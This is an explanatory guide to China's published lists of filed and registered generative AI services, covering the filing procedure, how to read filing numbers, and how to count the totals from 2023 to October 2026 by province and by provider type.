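# China's published lists of filed generative AI services: how to read, count and use them

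## What the lists are and how to read an entry

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed filing (备案), which companies must do before offering many such services to the public in mainland China. The CAC last added to the lists on 20 November 2026, in an announcement covering September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In those two months, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on the phone itself and one that offers human-like interaction. Local cyberspace offices also registered 224 applications and functions that call an already filed model. Registration (登记) is a lighter procedure than filing. By 31 October, the totals were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications.

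The CAC also mentioned, without naming it, one service whose filing details had changed. It was probably Apple Intelligence. On 9 November the Shanghai cyberspace office announced that Apple had extended its filing from phones to tablets and laptops, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026). The total rose by exactly the 133 new filings, so the change did not add to the count. A service can therefore be extended to new devices without a new entry.

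### Who must file, and how

The legal basis for filing is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the CAC and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company, university or laboratory that builds or uses a model without offering it to the public there, so a research model may never have an entry.

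Article 17 narrows the duty further, to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (as translated in the Library of Congress' *China*, 2023), meaning services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under older rules written for recommendation algorithms. An April 2023 draft would have required the security assessment of every provider.

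The scope of the narrower wording is unclear. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the duty covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. The article drew on official documents and interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing.

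Article 17 does not describe the procedure behind an entry; local authorities have done that. Shanghai's cyberspace office issued its instructions on 30 April 2024, as Mok noted in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau gives a fuller account in an undated guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

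1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and receives a form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts, some with its added moderation rules and some without them. The second kind presumably lets officials see what the bare model produces.
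4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model for safety. If the model passes, the office sends the case up to the national CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national CAC repeats both the document review and the technical review. It then issues a filing number, or the company has to start the filing again.

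### Three records that reports confuse

The CAC and its local offices keep three records of generative AI, and English-language reports often run them together.

| Record | What triggers it | Who handles it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed services | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The provincial office, then the national CAC | Provincial notices, then the CAC's national list |
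| Registered applications | A public application of the same kind that directly calls a filed model | The local cyberspace office | Local notices; the CAC publishes the count |
| Algorithm registry | A recommendation or "deep synthesis" algorithm in a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The CAC, through a separate online system | The registry's website and periodic deep synthesis lists |

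Registration is less demanding than filing. It typically applies to an app that sends users' questions to someone else's filed model through an API (a programming interface) and shows them the answers. The Guangzhou bureau does not require a security assessment report to register such an app. The bureau describes the same chain of approval, up to the national CAC, for both filing and registration, but the CAC now assigns registration to local offices. The CAC's account is the one to follow for current entries.

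The algorithm registry is older than both. It began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, and rules from late 2022 extended it to deep synthesis (algorithms that generate text, images, audio or video). Under the 2022 rules, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed called this filing largely a formality and the newer one much harder.

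Since deep synthesis and generative AI overlap, one model can have two records. The research firm Trivium China collected the CAC's data for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which gives two numbers for PengCheng Mind, a large model from Pengcheng National Laboratory: Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124 as a filed service, and 440305532159901240017 in the algorithm registry. Adding the two sets of records together would count it twice. The difference in size matters more, since in April 2025 Trivium had 3,234 deep synthesis records and 505 under the newer system. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports only 346 filed services on 31 March, so the 505 records probably include registered applications as well.

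The verb in an English-language report doesn't reliably show which record it refers to. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) describes filed services as "registered" and registered applications as "recorded". It is safer to check whether the report counts services that completed a procedure with the national CAC or applications that call an already filed model.

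A list of 41 companies from June 2023 almost certainly belongs to the algorithm registry, and a series of filed services should leave it out. It looks like the first list of filed services, and TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) presented it as part of a new legal framework for AI services, with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies. But the CAC did not issue the Interim Measures until the following month, so nobody could have filed under them. The list also sorted algorithms by type, such as image generation, voice synthesis and facial simulation, which fits the deep synthesis rules already in force.

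The CAC kept publishing deep synthesis lists after generative AI filing began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, it published the fifth batch on 11 April 2024. That was nine days after the first national list of filed generative AI services, so two CAC lists from the same month can be unrelated.

### The fields of an entry

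The first national list gave each service's model name, filing entity, territory and number, as the legal-research service DataGuidance reported in its notice *China*. Trivium's compilation also gives a date for each record.

The filing entity is a legal person whose name is often not the one the public knows. Apple Intelligence, for example, is filed under Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to a report by Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技, *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大*, 2026). Large Chinese groups file through many subsidiaries, so a search for the parent company's name will miss entries.

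The number combines several fields in one string. In Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, the place is Beijing, the model is MathGPT, a mathematics model from the education company TAL, and the last part reads as 16 October 2023. TAL's own page, TAL Education Group's *MathGPT*, puts the filing in November 2023, so the October date may mark an earlier step in the procedure rather than the completion of the filing. The dates in these numbers are therefore not a safe basis for a monthly series.

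The second example, ZhongYangQiYe-QianRang-202406200001, begins with *Zhongyang qiye* (中央企业) in place of a province. The term means "central enterprise", a company owned by the central government. QianRang is an air-travel model from a company under China's civil aviation authority. The number does not show where that company is based, so a count by province needs either a separate category for such entries or a second source for their addresses.

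The last part is also longer, with a date, 20 June 2024, followed by a serial, 0001. Trivium lists two more central-enterprise models, PetroChina's KunLun with 202408090002 and State Grid's GuangMing with 202410220006. The serial probably continues from one date to the next, because a daily restart would make GuangMing the sixth central-enterprise model of 22 October 2024, which is hard to believe. It does not run across the whole country, because a Ningxia model dated 23 July 2024 also has 0001. Each place therefore seems to have its own running serial, with central enterprises treated as one more place. If so, the highest serial for a province would give a rough check on its total since the new format began, but four numbers are weak evidence for the rule.

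Older numbers, such as those of MathGPT and PengCheng Mind, have no serial, so the format must have changed between late January and June 2024. Spelling also varies, and Zhejiang appears as "ZheJiang" in the number of a logistics model. Many names are Chinese phrases in Latin letters. That model's name, CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing, means "Cainiao logistics large model". Matching entries by the Chinese model name and filing entity will give fewer errors than matching by the middle part of the number.

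### When the lists appear

The first entries are older than the national list. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists eight companies and institutions, including Baidu and ByteDance, in the batch of 31 August 2023. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) reports a second batch in November 2023 and a third, of 14 models, in January 2024.

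On 2 April 2024 the CAC collected the entries on its website. DataGuidance reported that, under the arrangement the CAC announced then, local offices publish each completed filing and the CAC compiles their notices. Updates were irregular at first; Bit Wise knew of only two national releases, in April and August 2024.

During 2025 the CAC settled into announcing new filings every two months. It announced the filings of July and August 2025 on 10 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and those of March and April 2026 on 13 May, according to a later Digital Policy Alert entry. The financial outlet Yicai dates the announcement for July and August 2026 to 14 September, in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These three announcements and the November one came 10 to 20 days after the periods they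 covered. A special list of services that run on phones, published in July 2026, was not part of this two-month schedule.

The November 2026 announcement still links to the CAC page of 2 April 2024, which the Guangzhou bureau describes as regularly updated. The CAC therefore appears to keep a single, growing list on that page. Saving dated copies makes it possible to check later how the list stood on a given date.

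Provincial notices can show filings that the CAC's national list does not yet include. Beijing reported six new filings on 28 October 2026, in 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong reported 36 on 24 November, four days after the national announcement, in 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Local offices announce registrations in separate notices, such as the one for 106 Beijing applications in 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A service that completed filing on 1 September would have waited more than eleven weeks for the national announcement, so its absence from the CAC's list does not prove that it is unfiled.

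### The number inside the product

An application already online must state which filed or registered service it uses, including the model name and number, in a prominent place or on its product details page. The CAC distinguishes a filing number (备案号) from an "online number" (上线编号). The Guangzhou bureau explains that filed models receive a filing number and registered models receive an online number.

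This lets a researcher work backwards from a product. An app may be missing from the national list because it runs on another company's model, and the notice inside the app should identify that model. A product may also display a number from the algorithm registry, because the deep synthesis rules have their own display requirement. In Trivium's data, the algorithm registry's numbers are all digits, while a filed service's number begins with a place name.

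### A record or a licence?

It is disputed whether a company that files a service merely notifies the regulator, as the Chinese word for filing suggests, or needs its approval. The answer determines whether an entry shows that the regulator was satisfied with the model's safety or only that the company notified it. Bit Wise quotes two scholars of China's AI policy who disagree. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that "in practice regulators began treating the registration process more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model's safety.

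The legal text gives Zhang some support, because Article 17 refers providers to the rules on recommendation algorithms, which allow filing after launch. But the lawyers interviewed between April and June 2024 described a different practice, in which officials test models before launch through accounts the company has set up, and the company keeps fine-tuning the model until the CAC is satisfied. The lawyers agreed that the tests focus on content security but disagreed about the role of provincial offices. Some said these offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may have to repeat this for a long time.

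Those interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing. But the Guangzhou guide, an official document, describes the same loop, with two levels of technical review and a filing number issued only at the end. In a newer case, 凤凰网科技 reported that Apple completed filing for phones in July 2026, opened some functions in a test version on 4 November and planned the public release for December. A licensing system would produce that order, but the case is weak evidence alone, because a careful company would also file early under a system of simple notification, and Apple had a Chinese model to prepare in the meantime.

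Press wording is not enough to establish what a listing means. Xinhua called 346 services "filed", while TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) describes the CAC as giving the same services "the green light".

On balance, Sheehan's reading fits filed services better. Zhang's description is now a better fit for registration, where a local office handles an application built on a model that has already been through the tests.

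If filing works as a licence, an entry means that officials tested some version of the service, mainly for content, and accepted it. The monthly numbers then depend on how fast officials work as well as on how much companies build. If filing were simply a record of services that companies had declared, the list would be close to a census of launches.

A model's absence from the lists is also hard to interpret, because the CAC doesn't publish failed or pending cases. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed filing. The remaining models were not necessarily refused. Bit Wise points out that academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and these institutions may never have meant to offer them to the public.

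## Counting the services from 2023 to October 2026

The cumulative total of filed services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 1,245 on 31 October 2026. Since the end of 2024, the CAC has given a new total every two or three months, so most of the series can be copied directly, but a few totals have to be calculated.

### The series

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) takes its totals for December 2023, August 2024 and December 2024 from a CAC report. The March 2024 figure is the number of entries on the first national list, dated 2 April. For registered applications, the first count is 105 at the end of 2024, all registered that year, from *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (MLex, 2025). *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives 435 at the end of 2025, of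 which 330 were new. The remaining 105 match the 2024 count.

For August 2025, China Daily (2025) cites a figure of 538 filed services from a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, but gives no number of registered applications. That number can be calculated from the next announcement. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) reports that 35 new registrations had brought the total to 306 by 1 November, so the total was 271 at the end of August. Subtracting the 73 new filings from the new total of 611 gives 538, which confirms the published figure.

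Digital Policy Alert reports 72 new filings and 49 new registrations for April 2026. Adding these to the February totals gives 868 filings and 530 registrations. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 filings and 68 registrations for May and June, and subtracting these from the June totals gives the same figures.

| Date | Filed services | Added since previous row | Registered applications | Added since previous row | Source |
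|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | 64 | – | – | – | Cui |
| Mar 2024 | 117 | 53 | – | – | First national list |
| Aug 2024 | 188 | 71 | – | – | Cui |
| Dec 2024 | 302 | 114 | 105 | 105 (whole year) | MLex |
| Mar 2025 | 346 | 44 | 159 (derived) | 54 | Xinhua; MLex |
| Jun 2025 | 439 | 93 | 233 | 74 | MLex |
| Aug 2025 | 538 | 99 | 271 (derived) | 38 | China Daily; GMT8 Press |
| 1 Nov 2025 | 611 | 73 | 306 | 35 | GMT8 Press |
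| Dec 2025 | 748 | 137 | 435 | 129 | MLex |
| Feb 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Apr 2026 | 868 (derived) | 72 | 530 (derived) | 49 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Jun 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 | Yicai |
| Aug 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 | Yicai (第一财经) |
| Oct 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 | CAC (国家网信办) |

The rows cover periods of two to five months, so the additions can be compared only as monthly rates. The rates for the periods just before and just after the August 2024 total are approximate because the exact day of that total is uncertain.

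Counts after October 2026 may not be comparable with those in the table. On 9 November the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, and closed the older algorithm filing system. The public can search the new system, but a count of everything in it would combine records that the CAC has so far counted separately.

### How fast the totals have grown

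| Period | New filings | Per month | New registrations | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 105 | 9 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| Jan–Oct 2025 | 309 | 31 | 201 | 20 |
| Jan–Oct 2026 | 497 | 50 | 520 | 52 |

In the first ten months of 2026, filings were 61% higher than in the same months of 2025, and registrations were about two and a half times as high. Comparing those ten months with the whole of 2025 understates the growth, because November and December 2025 had 137 filings, more than any other two-month period in the series.

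Growth multiples are less useful because a small starting total inflates them. 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026) puts Guangdong's growth at 23-fold in three years, but the province started from 8 services. The national total multiplied by 4.7 in 2024 and by 2.5 in 2025, even though far more services completed filing in 2025.

A single two-month period is a poor guide to the year. Multiplying the 137 filings of November and December 2025 by six gives an annual rate of 822, but doing the same with the 48 of January and February 2026 gives 288. The first quarter of 2025 was also slow, with 44 filings in three months after 114 in the last part of 2024. A rush before the end of the year and a pause around the Chinese New Year would produce this pattern, but the first quarter of 2024 doesn't show a similar slowdown. Twelve-month periods are safer to use until there are more winters to compare.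 In the twelve months to October 2026, 634 services completed filing, or about 53 a month.

Registrations outnumbered filings by 520 to 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Filings were ahead by 364 to 296 at the end of August, but September and October added 224 registrations and 133 filings.

Beijing's single notice of 106 registered applications may explain much of that jump. Shanghai's notices in the second half of 2026 typically added 4 to 13. If the Beijing batch falls within the October total, it makes up almost half of the 224, and without it filings would still be ahead for the year.

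Registrations rose from 31% of new entries of both kinds in 2024 to 43% in 2025 and 51% in the first ten months of 2026. Without Beijing's batch of 106, the last figure would be 45%, still higher than in 2025.

### What might explain the pace

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and many new entries seem to have followed. Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, sorted records up to November 2025 into models that companies had developed, by training or fine-tuning, and models they had only deployed, through an API or by running an open model unchanged. Deployments rose sharply about three months after R1, and newly developed models did so about six months after. Qian estimates that review takes two to three months for deployments and two to five for developed models, so companies that reacted quickly to R1 would have reached the lists at about those times.

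The CAC's totals follow a similar pattern, but they count largely the same records, so they are not independent evidence for Qian's finding. Registrations rose from 54 in the first quarter of 2025 to 74 in the second, then fell to 38 in July and August. Over the same periods, filings rose from about 15 a month to 31, and then to almost 50. Companies also had a reason to hurry, because the number of generative AI users in China had grown by 266 million in six months, to 515 million in June 2025, according to China Daily.

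But filings rose similarly in 2026, from 24 a month in January and February to 60 a month in May and June, more than a year after R1's release. Some of the rise in 2025 may therefore have been an ordinary recovery after a slow winter. The short-lived bump in registrations is somewhat better evidence of an R1 effect, since registrations in 2026 kept climbing through the summer and autumn, but the bump was only about twenty applications.

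R1 itself added nothing to the count because all of DeepSeek's versions share one entry, as Qian notes. Any effect must have come through other companies' services. Testing for it would require knowing which model each new service was built on, which the totals don't include. A wave of services built on R1 in mid-2025 fits the timing and press reports of companies rushing to adopt DeepSeek, but it is a weak explanation for the faster pace of 2026.

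The review lag is better documented, but a constant lag doesn't change the slope of the curve. If every service waits four months, the whole curve moves four months later. The pace changes only if the waiting time changes, and then only while officials clear the backlog. If the CAC had cut the wait from five months to two during 2025, it would have produced a one-time gain of about 110 filings, at that year's rate of 37 a month. Filings rose by 208 from 2024 to 2025, so even this large cut would account for only about half of the increase.

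The CAC appears to have wanted to speed up its reviews. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering the full procedure only for riskier models. In August of that year, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing procedure and lower companies' compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024). Filings picked up that autumn but slowed again in early 2025. Faster reviews would fit some of these dates, but without average review times for each year, they remain only a possibility.

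For registrations, the lighter procedure is almost by definition part of the explanation, and more companies can use it. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026) describes businesses adding generative AI to customer service, marketing, training and office work through APIs and online software. It also says that companies often give too little weight to the question of whether they may go live straight after connecting a model. Some of the new registrations could therefore be for functions that were already online.

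The lighter route had existed since 2024, so it cannot by itself explain why registrations jumped in the second half of 2026. There is also little sign that it drew many services away from filing, since filings rose over the same period, although they might have risen faster without it.

Local subsidies give companies a reason to file. Qian found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, which is enough to matter to a small company. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, while the national pace of filings was also rising. It is unknown how many filings these rewards produced. Comparing filings in districts before and after they changed their rewards would be a better test than the national series.

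New categories of service, by contrast, explain very little. The CAC's announcements for July to October 2026 include ten services that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction, together about 4% of the 257 filings in those four months.

### Common counting errors

The October 2026 totals for filed models and registered applications add up to 2,200, but this is not the number of Chinese AI models, because the sum counts a filed model again each time another company registers an app built on it. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), from the Beijing government, also adds the two counts. It gives the city 30% of the country's filed models and, after adding its 147 registered applications, 35% of the combined total. The 35% figure is hard to reproduce, because those 147 are 34% of the national total for registered applications at the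 end of 2025, and a combined share cannot be higher than both of the shares it combines. The city may have used an earlier national total.

The special lists of services that run on phones can also lead to double counting. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reports that the CAC listed seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, on 15 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert records another list of three on 23 September. The regular announcements for July–August and September–October include seven and three such services, almost certainly the same ones, so adding the special lists would make the October total ten too high.

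The date on which a service completes filing is not its launch date. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026) calls one such update "a regulatory milestone rather than a model or app launch". Those 11 appear to have been registered applications, judging by the headline of the Shanghai notice in Yicai (第一财经), so the 211 does not belong in a series of filed services. Qian estimates that the dates in the records typically run about three months behind development or deployment, but the public launch may also come well after filing is complete. A chart of filings by month therefore shows when reviews ended, and it omits almost all new versions of models already filed.

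Officials' round figures distort a series of list totals when they are added to it. In early August 2024 a CAC vice minister spoke of more than 180 approved models, according to TechNode. The CAC's later report gives 188 for that month, and on 12 August Zhuang told Xinhua there were more than 190. These are better read as three descriptions of about the same number, and 188 is the one to use. Plotting all three would make it look as if the number had grown rapidly within days. The "more than 490" that Cui quotes from another CAC official on 30 July 2025 is a useful rough check because it lies about halfway between the June and August totals, but it should not have its own row.

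Some reports also treat a cumulative total as if all of it were recent. Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs* describes the 188 models as more than one approval a day over the previous six months. But 64 of them had completed filing by the end of 2023, and the other 124 took about seven and a half months, or about one every two days. MLex makes a similar mistake when it dates the 748 filings from April 2024, when the first national list appeared. Over the 21 months to the end of 2025, the average is 36 filings a month if the 117 services on that first list are included, and 30 if they are not.

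The total probably doesn't fall when a service closes. Article 17 of the Interim Measures provides for cancelling a filing, as Bit Wise points out, but the November 2026 announcement from the CAC (国家网信办) reports no cancellations, and the published summaries of earlier announcements mention none. From the end of 2025 to October 2026, both totals rose by exactly the number of new entries the CAC announced. It is hard to believe that no company has shut down a product in three years of filings, so 1,245 is most likely the number of services that have ever completed filing, including those that have since closed. The number still running is probably lower, and the CAC does not publish it.

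## Sorting the lists by province and type of provider

Sorting entries by province is fairly easy because nearly every filing number begins with one. Sorting them by type of provider takes more work because an entry names the filing entity but not its owner.

### Choices to make before counting

Companies file through their local cyberspace office, so the place in an entry is generally where the legal entity is registered, though its engineers may work elsewhere. Tesla's in-car voice model counts towards Shanghai because Tesla (Shanghai) Co. filed it (Internet Info Agency, 2026), but the entry does not show where Tesla developed it. Local regulators and subsidy programmes deal with legal entities, so the registered address is the right choice for studying them. A study of where AI engineers work needs another source, such as job advertisements.

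A second problem is that large groups can file through companies registered in different provinces. The records that Trivium China links to Alibaba include the logistics company Cainiao, the office app DingTalk and the food-delivery service Ele.me. Ele.me's number in the algorithm registry begins with 310107, the official code for a district of Shanghai, while DingTalk's begins with 330110, the code for a district of Hangzhou, in Zhejiang. A count by registered address therefore splits Alibaba between Shanghai and Zhejiang, while a count by parent company puts everything in Zhejiang. It is best to keep the filing entity and the parent in separate columns.

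"State-affiliated" is the hardest label to apply. Trivium uses it for wholly state-owned enterprises, state laboratories, affiliates of state media, some university-backed companies, and any company partly owned by a state investment fund. Under that rule, a start-up with a small investment from a city fund falls into the same group as PetroChina. Trivium lists Huawei and ByteDance as private and expects some readers to disagree. Recording state control separately from state shareholding would show how much a result depends on the definition.

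### The newest provincial totals

The CAC's announcements give only national totals, so provincial totals have to come from local notices, usually through the press. For Shanghai, 界面新闻's *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives 205 filed services on 9 September, and a later 界面新闻 notice gives 213 on 11 November. Guangdong had 230 on the same day, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and 266 two weeks later.

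The figure for Zhejiang is weaker. It comes from 金融界's *浙江推进AI重大项目，核心产业营收增23.6%，备案大模型达90个* (2026), an item that the site itself labels as AI-generated.

| Place | Filed services | Date | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 325 | 28 Oct 2026 | 26% of 1,245 |
| Guangdong | 230 | 11 Nov 2026 | 18% of 1,245 |
| Guangdong | 266 | 24 Nov 2026 | 21% of 1,245 |
| Shanghai | 213 | 11 Nov 2026 | 17% of 1,245 |
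| Zhejiang | 90 | Mid-2026 | 9–10% of 868–988 |

Jiangsu has no row because the only available figure is Trivium's 186 records from April 2025, most of which come from the algorithm registry. Counting Jiangsu's entries on the CAC's own list would give a proper total.

Guangdong has two rows because one notice on 24 November added 36 services. If those services completed filing by the end of October, 266 is the right number to compare with the national total. If they completed it in November, the province's share at the end of October was about 18%.

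Guangdong now ranks second in the country, according to 邹 (2026), in *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二*. On 3 September, it was second with 194 filed services, according to 东方财富网's *广东省新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), while Shanghai had 188. Six days later, Shanghai added 17 and took second place. Provinces publish in batches, so a ranking built from notices of different dates can reflect which province published most recently.

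Award ceremonies can also lead to double counting. On 4 December Guangdong handed out certificates for 35 newly filed models, but 邹 gives a total of 266, the same as the notice ten days earlier, so the 35 were almost certainly already in the count.

Registered applications are distributed differently from filings. Beijing had 352 on 19 November, according to 第一财经, and Shanghai had 278 a week later, according to 第一财经's *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong had only 47 in April, according to a notice listed by Yicai. Adding filings and registrations together would therefore probably put Shanghai ahead of Guangdong. Shanghai may have more companies that build on other companies' models, or its officials may send more borderline cases down the lighter route, but we can't tell which from the totals.

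### How the date and the denominator change a share

Beijing had 209 filed services on 31 December 2025, according to 智通財經 (2025). That was 28% of the 748 filed nationwide. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), published eight days later, put the city's share at 30%. Its breakdowns add up to 201 models, so the city was using a slightly older count.

| Beijing's filed services | National total | Share |
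|---|---|---|
| 209 (31 Dec 2025) | 611 (1 Nov 2025) | 34% |
| 201 (before 31 Dec 2025) | About 670 (inferred) | 30% |
| 209 (31 Dec 2025) | 748 (31 Dec 2025) | 28% |
| 209 (31 Dec 2025) | 796 (28 Feb 2026) | 26% |

The city's 30% is correct if the national total was about 670 filings when the city counted, a number the country passed in November or December. The same assumption explains the city's 35% share of filings and registrations combined. Beijing's 201 filings and 147 registrations make 348, or 35% of about 994. Subtracting the 670 filings leaves 324 registrations nationwide, which is also between the published totals for 1 November and 31 December. The city probably used an internal count from late 2025, so its percentages were out of date when it published them.

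A provincial total is best compared with the national total closest in date. If the dates differ, giving the province's share as a range is safer. Beijing had 319 filed services on 24 September 2026 (北京日报, *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), which is 29% of the August national total and 26% of the October one.

### Trivium China's study of April 2025

Trivium's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* sorts Chinese generative AI by provider in more detail than any official breakdown. Trivium merged the CAC's deep synthesis records and newer generative AI records into one spreadsheet that anyone can download, then added its own tags for state affiliation, sector and well-known parent companies.

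To determine state affiliation, Trivium ran bulk queries against Chinese state databases and checked a sample of the results. It had DeepSeek assign each record to one sector, then reviewed 500 of the assignments. Trivium calls the findings preliminary and expects small errors and a few duplicates.

| Measure | Trivium's result |
|---|---|
| Records | 3,739, under 2,353 company names |
| Top five places | Beijing 1,060; Guangdong 735; Shanghai 616; Zhejiang 381; Jiangsu 186 (nearly 80% together) |
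| State-affiliated | About 834 records (22%) |
| Foreign multinationals | 19 records (0.5%) from 13 companies |
| Largest sectors | Multimedia 1,114; general-purpose 939; education 222; health 203; e-commerce 151 |
| Selected companies | Alibaba and its affiliate Ant 66; Tencent 52; NetEase 37; Baidu 24; ByteDance 20; DeepSeek 3 |

Trivium guesses that the 2,353 names represent about 2,000 companies once subsidiaries are merged. It considers the 1,104 records for tools offered to other businesses, which come from about 650 companies, more likely to involve advanced development. The 20 well-known companies in its table account for only 341 records, or 9%, so most records come from much less familiar companies.

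Only 505 of the 3,739 records belong to the newer system, which matches the number of filings and registrations completed by the end of March 2025. The other 86% come from the algorithm registry, so Trivium's percentages mainly describe the registry. The overall state-affiliated share could be 22% whether none or all of the 505 newer records were state-affiliated.

Other findings have the same limit. Trivium estimates that the CAC approved 250 to 300 tools a month, but filings and registrations together averaged only about 33 a month in the first quarter of 2025. Trivium also found 971 records with "large model" in their names, but there are only 505 newer records, so at least 466 of the 971 must come from the algorithm registry.

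Alibaba has 66 records and DeepSeek has 3. As Trivium points out, these counts are a poor guide to the two companies' research, because a company with more subsidiaries and apps needs more records.

Trivium gives China's three state telecom companies a total of 75 records, but its figures for each company add up to 85 (41 for China Mobile, 38 for China Telecom and 6 for China Unicom). The 38 is probably a typing error for 28, which would make the total correct. The provincial table adds up to 3,726, which is 13 short of the overall total. The gap may be due to central-enterprise entries, which have no province in their record numbers.

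The two kinds of record are on separate tabs of the spreadsheet, so a researcher can repeat the sorting for the 505 newer records alone. However, the filed list has more than tripled since then.

### Breakdowns of the filed list alone

The CAC publishes no national breakdown by type of provider, but the Beijing Municipal Government has described its own part of the list. Of the 201 models it counted, companies developed 92 independently and fine-tuned 109 from models already filed. The city classes 121 as general-purpose and 80 as made for a particular industry. 164 are text models, and the other 37 are multimodal, meaning they also handle material such as images or sound.

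General-purpose models make up 60% of Beijing's filed list but 25% of Trivium's records, where multimedia tools are the largest group. The two sources' definitions are not identical, but a difference in this direction is expected because the deep synthesis rules cover many face-swapping, voice and image tools.

Guangdong released a report on the structure of its 195 filed models in October 2026, according to 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026). At the end of June, Guangzhou had 94 of the province's then 164 filed models, or 57%, according to 黎's *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型* (2026). All the other cities, including Shenzhen, where Tencent and Huawei are based, had 70 between them, so the number of filings in a city is a poor measure of the size of its AI companies.

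### Who the providers are

Platform companies often file specialised models through subsidiaries, as Alibaba does through Cainiao. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have few records because they have few products. Many smaller providers serve one market. The 32 models that received certificates in Guangdong in July 2026 included several for schools and three for emotional companionship or mental health, according to 黎.

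State enterprises mostly file models for their own industries, and the filing entity may not have done most of the technical work. PetroChina developed KunLun, an oil and gas model, with China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, according to state media reports cited by Trivium. State Grid said it would use DeepSeek to improve its GuangMing model. A private company may also work mainly for the state. The company behind Ningxia's XiYan model is private, but its chatbot answers questions about social security and housing funds.

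Research institutions are a separate group, though Trivium counts them as state-affiliated. Pengcheng National Laboratory has filed PengCheng Mind. Zhejiang Laboratory's GeoGPT, a model for geographic research, appears in Trivium's data only with an algorithm registry number.

Universities and hospitals are harder to count, and neither Trivium nor Beijing reports them separately. Searching the filing-entity field for 大学 (university) and 医院 (hospital) should find those that filed in their own names, but it will miss companies they own. Medical models don't necessarily come from hospitals either, since Trivium's healthcare examples include Tencent, Baidu and GE.

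All 19 foreign records in Trivium's data have the all-digit numbers of the algorithm registry, so Trivium found no foreign multinational among the 505 newer records. The 19 records belong to 13 companies, including Amazon, Samsung, IKEA and Canva. Most of them used AI to support an existing business. IKEA's tool, for example, recommends products in its shopping app. Trivium may have missed joint ventures, because it did not examine ownership closely.

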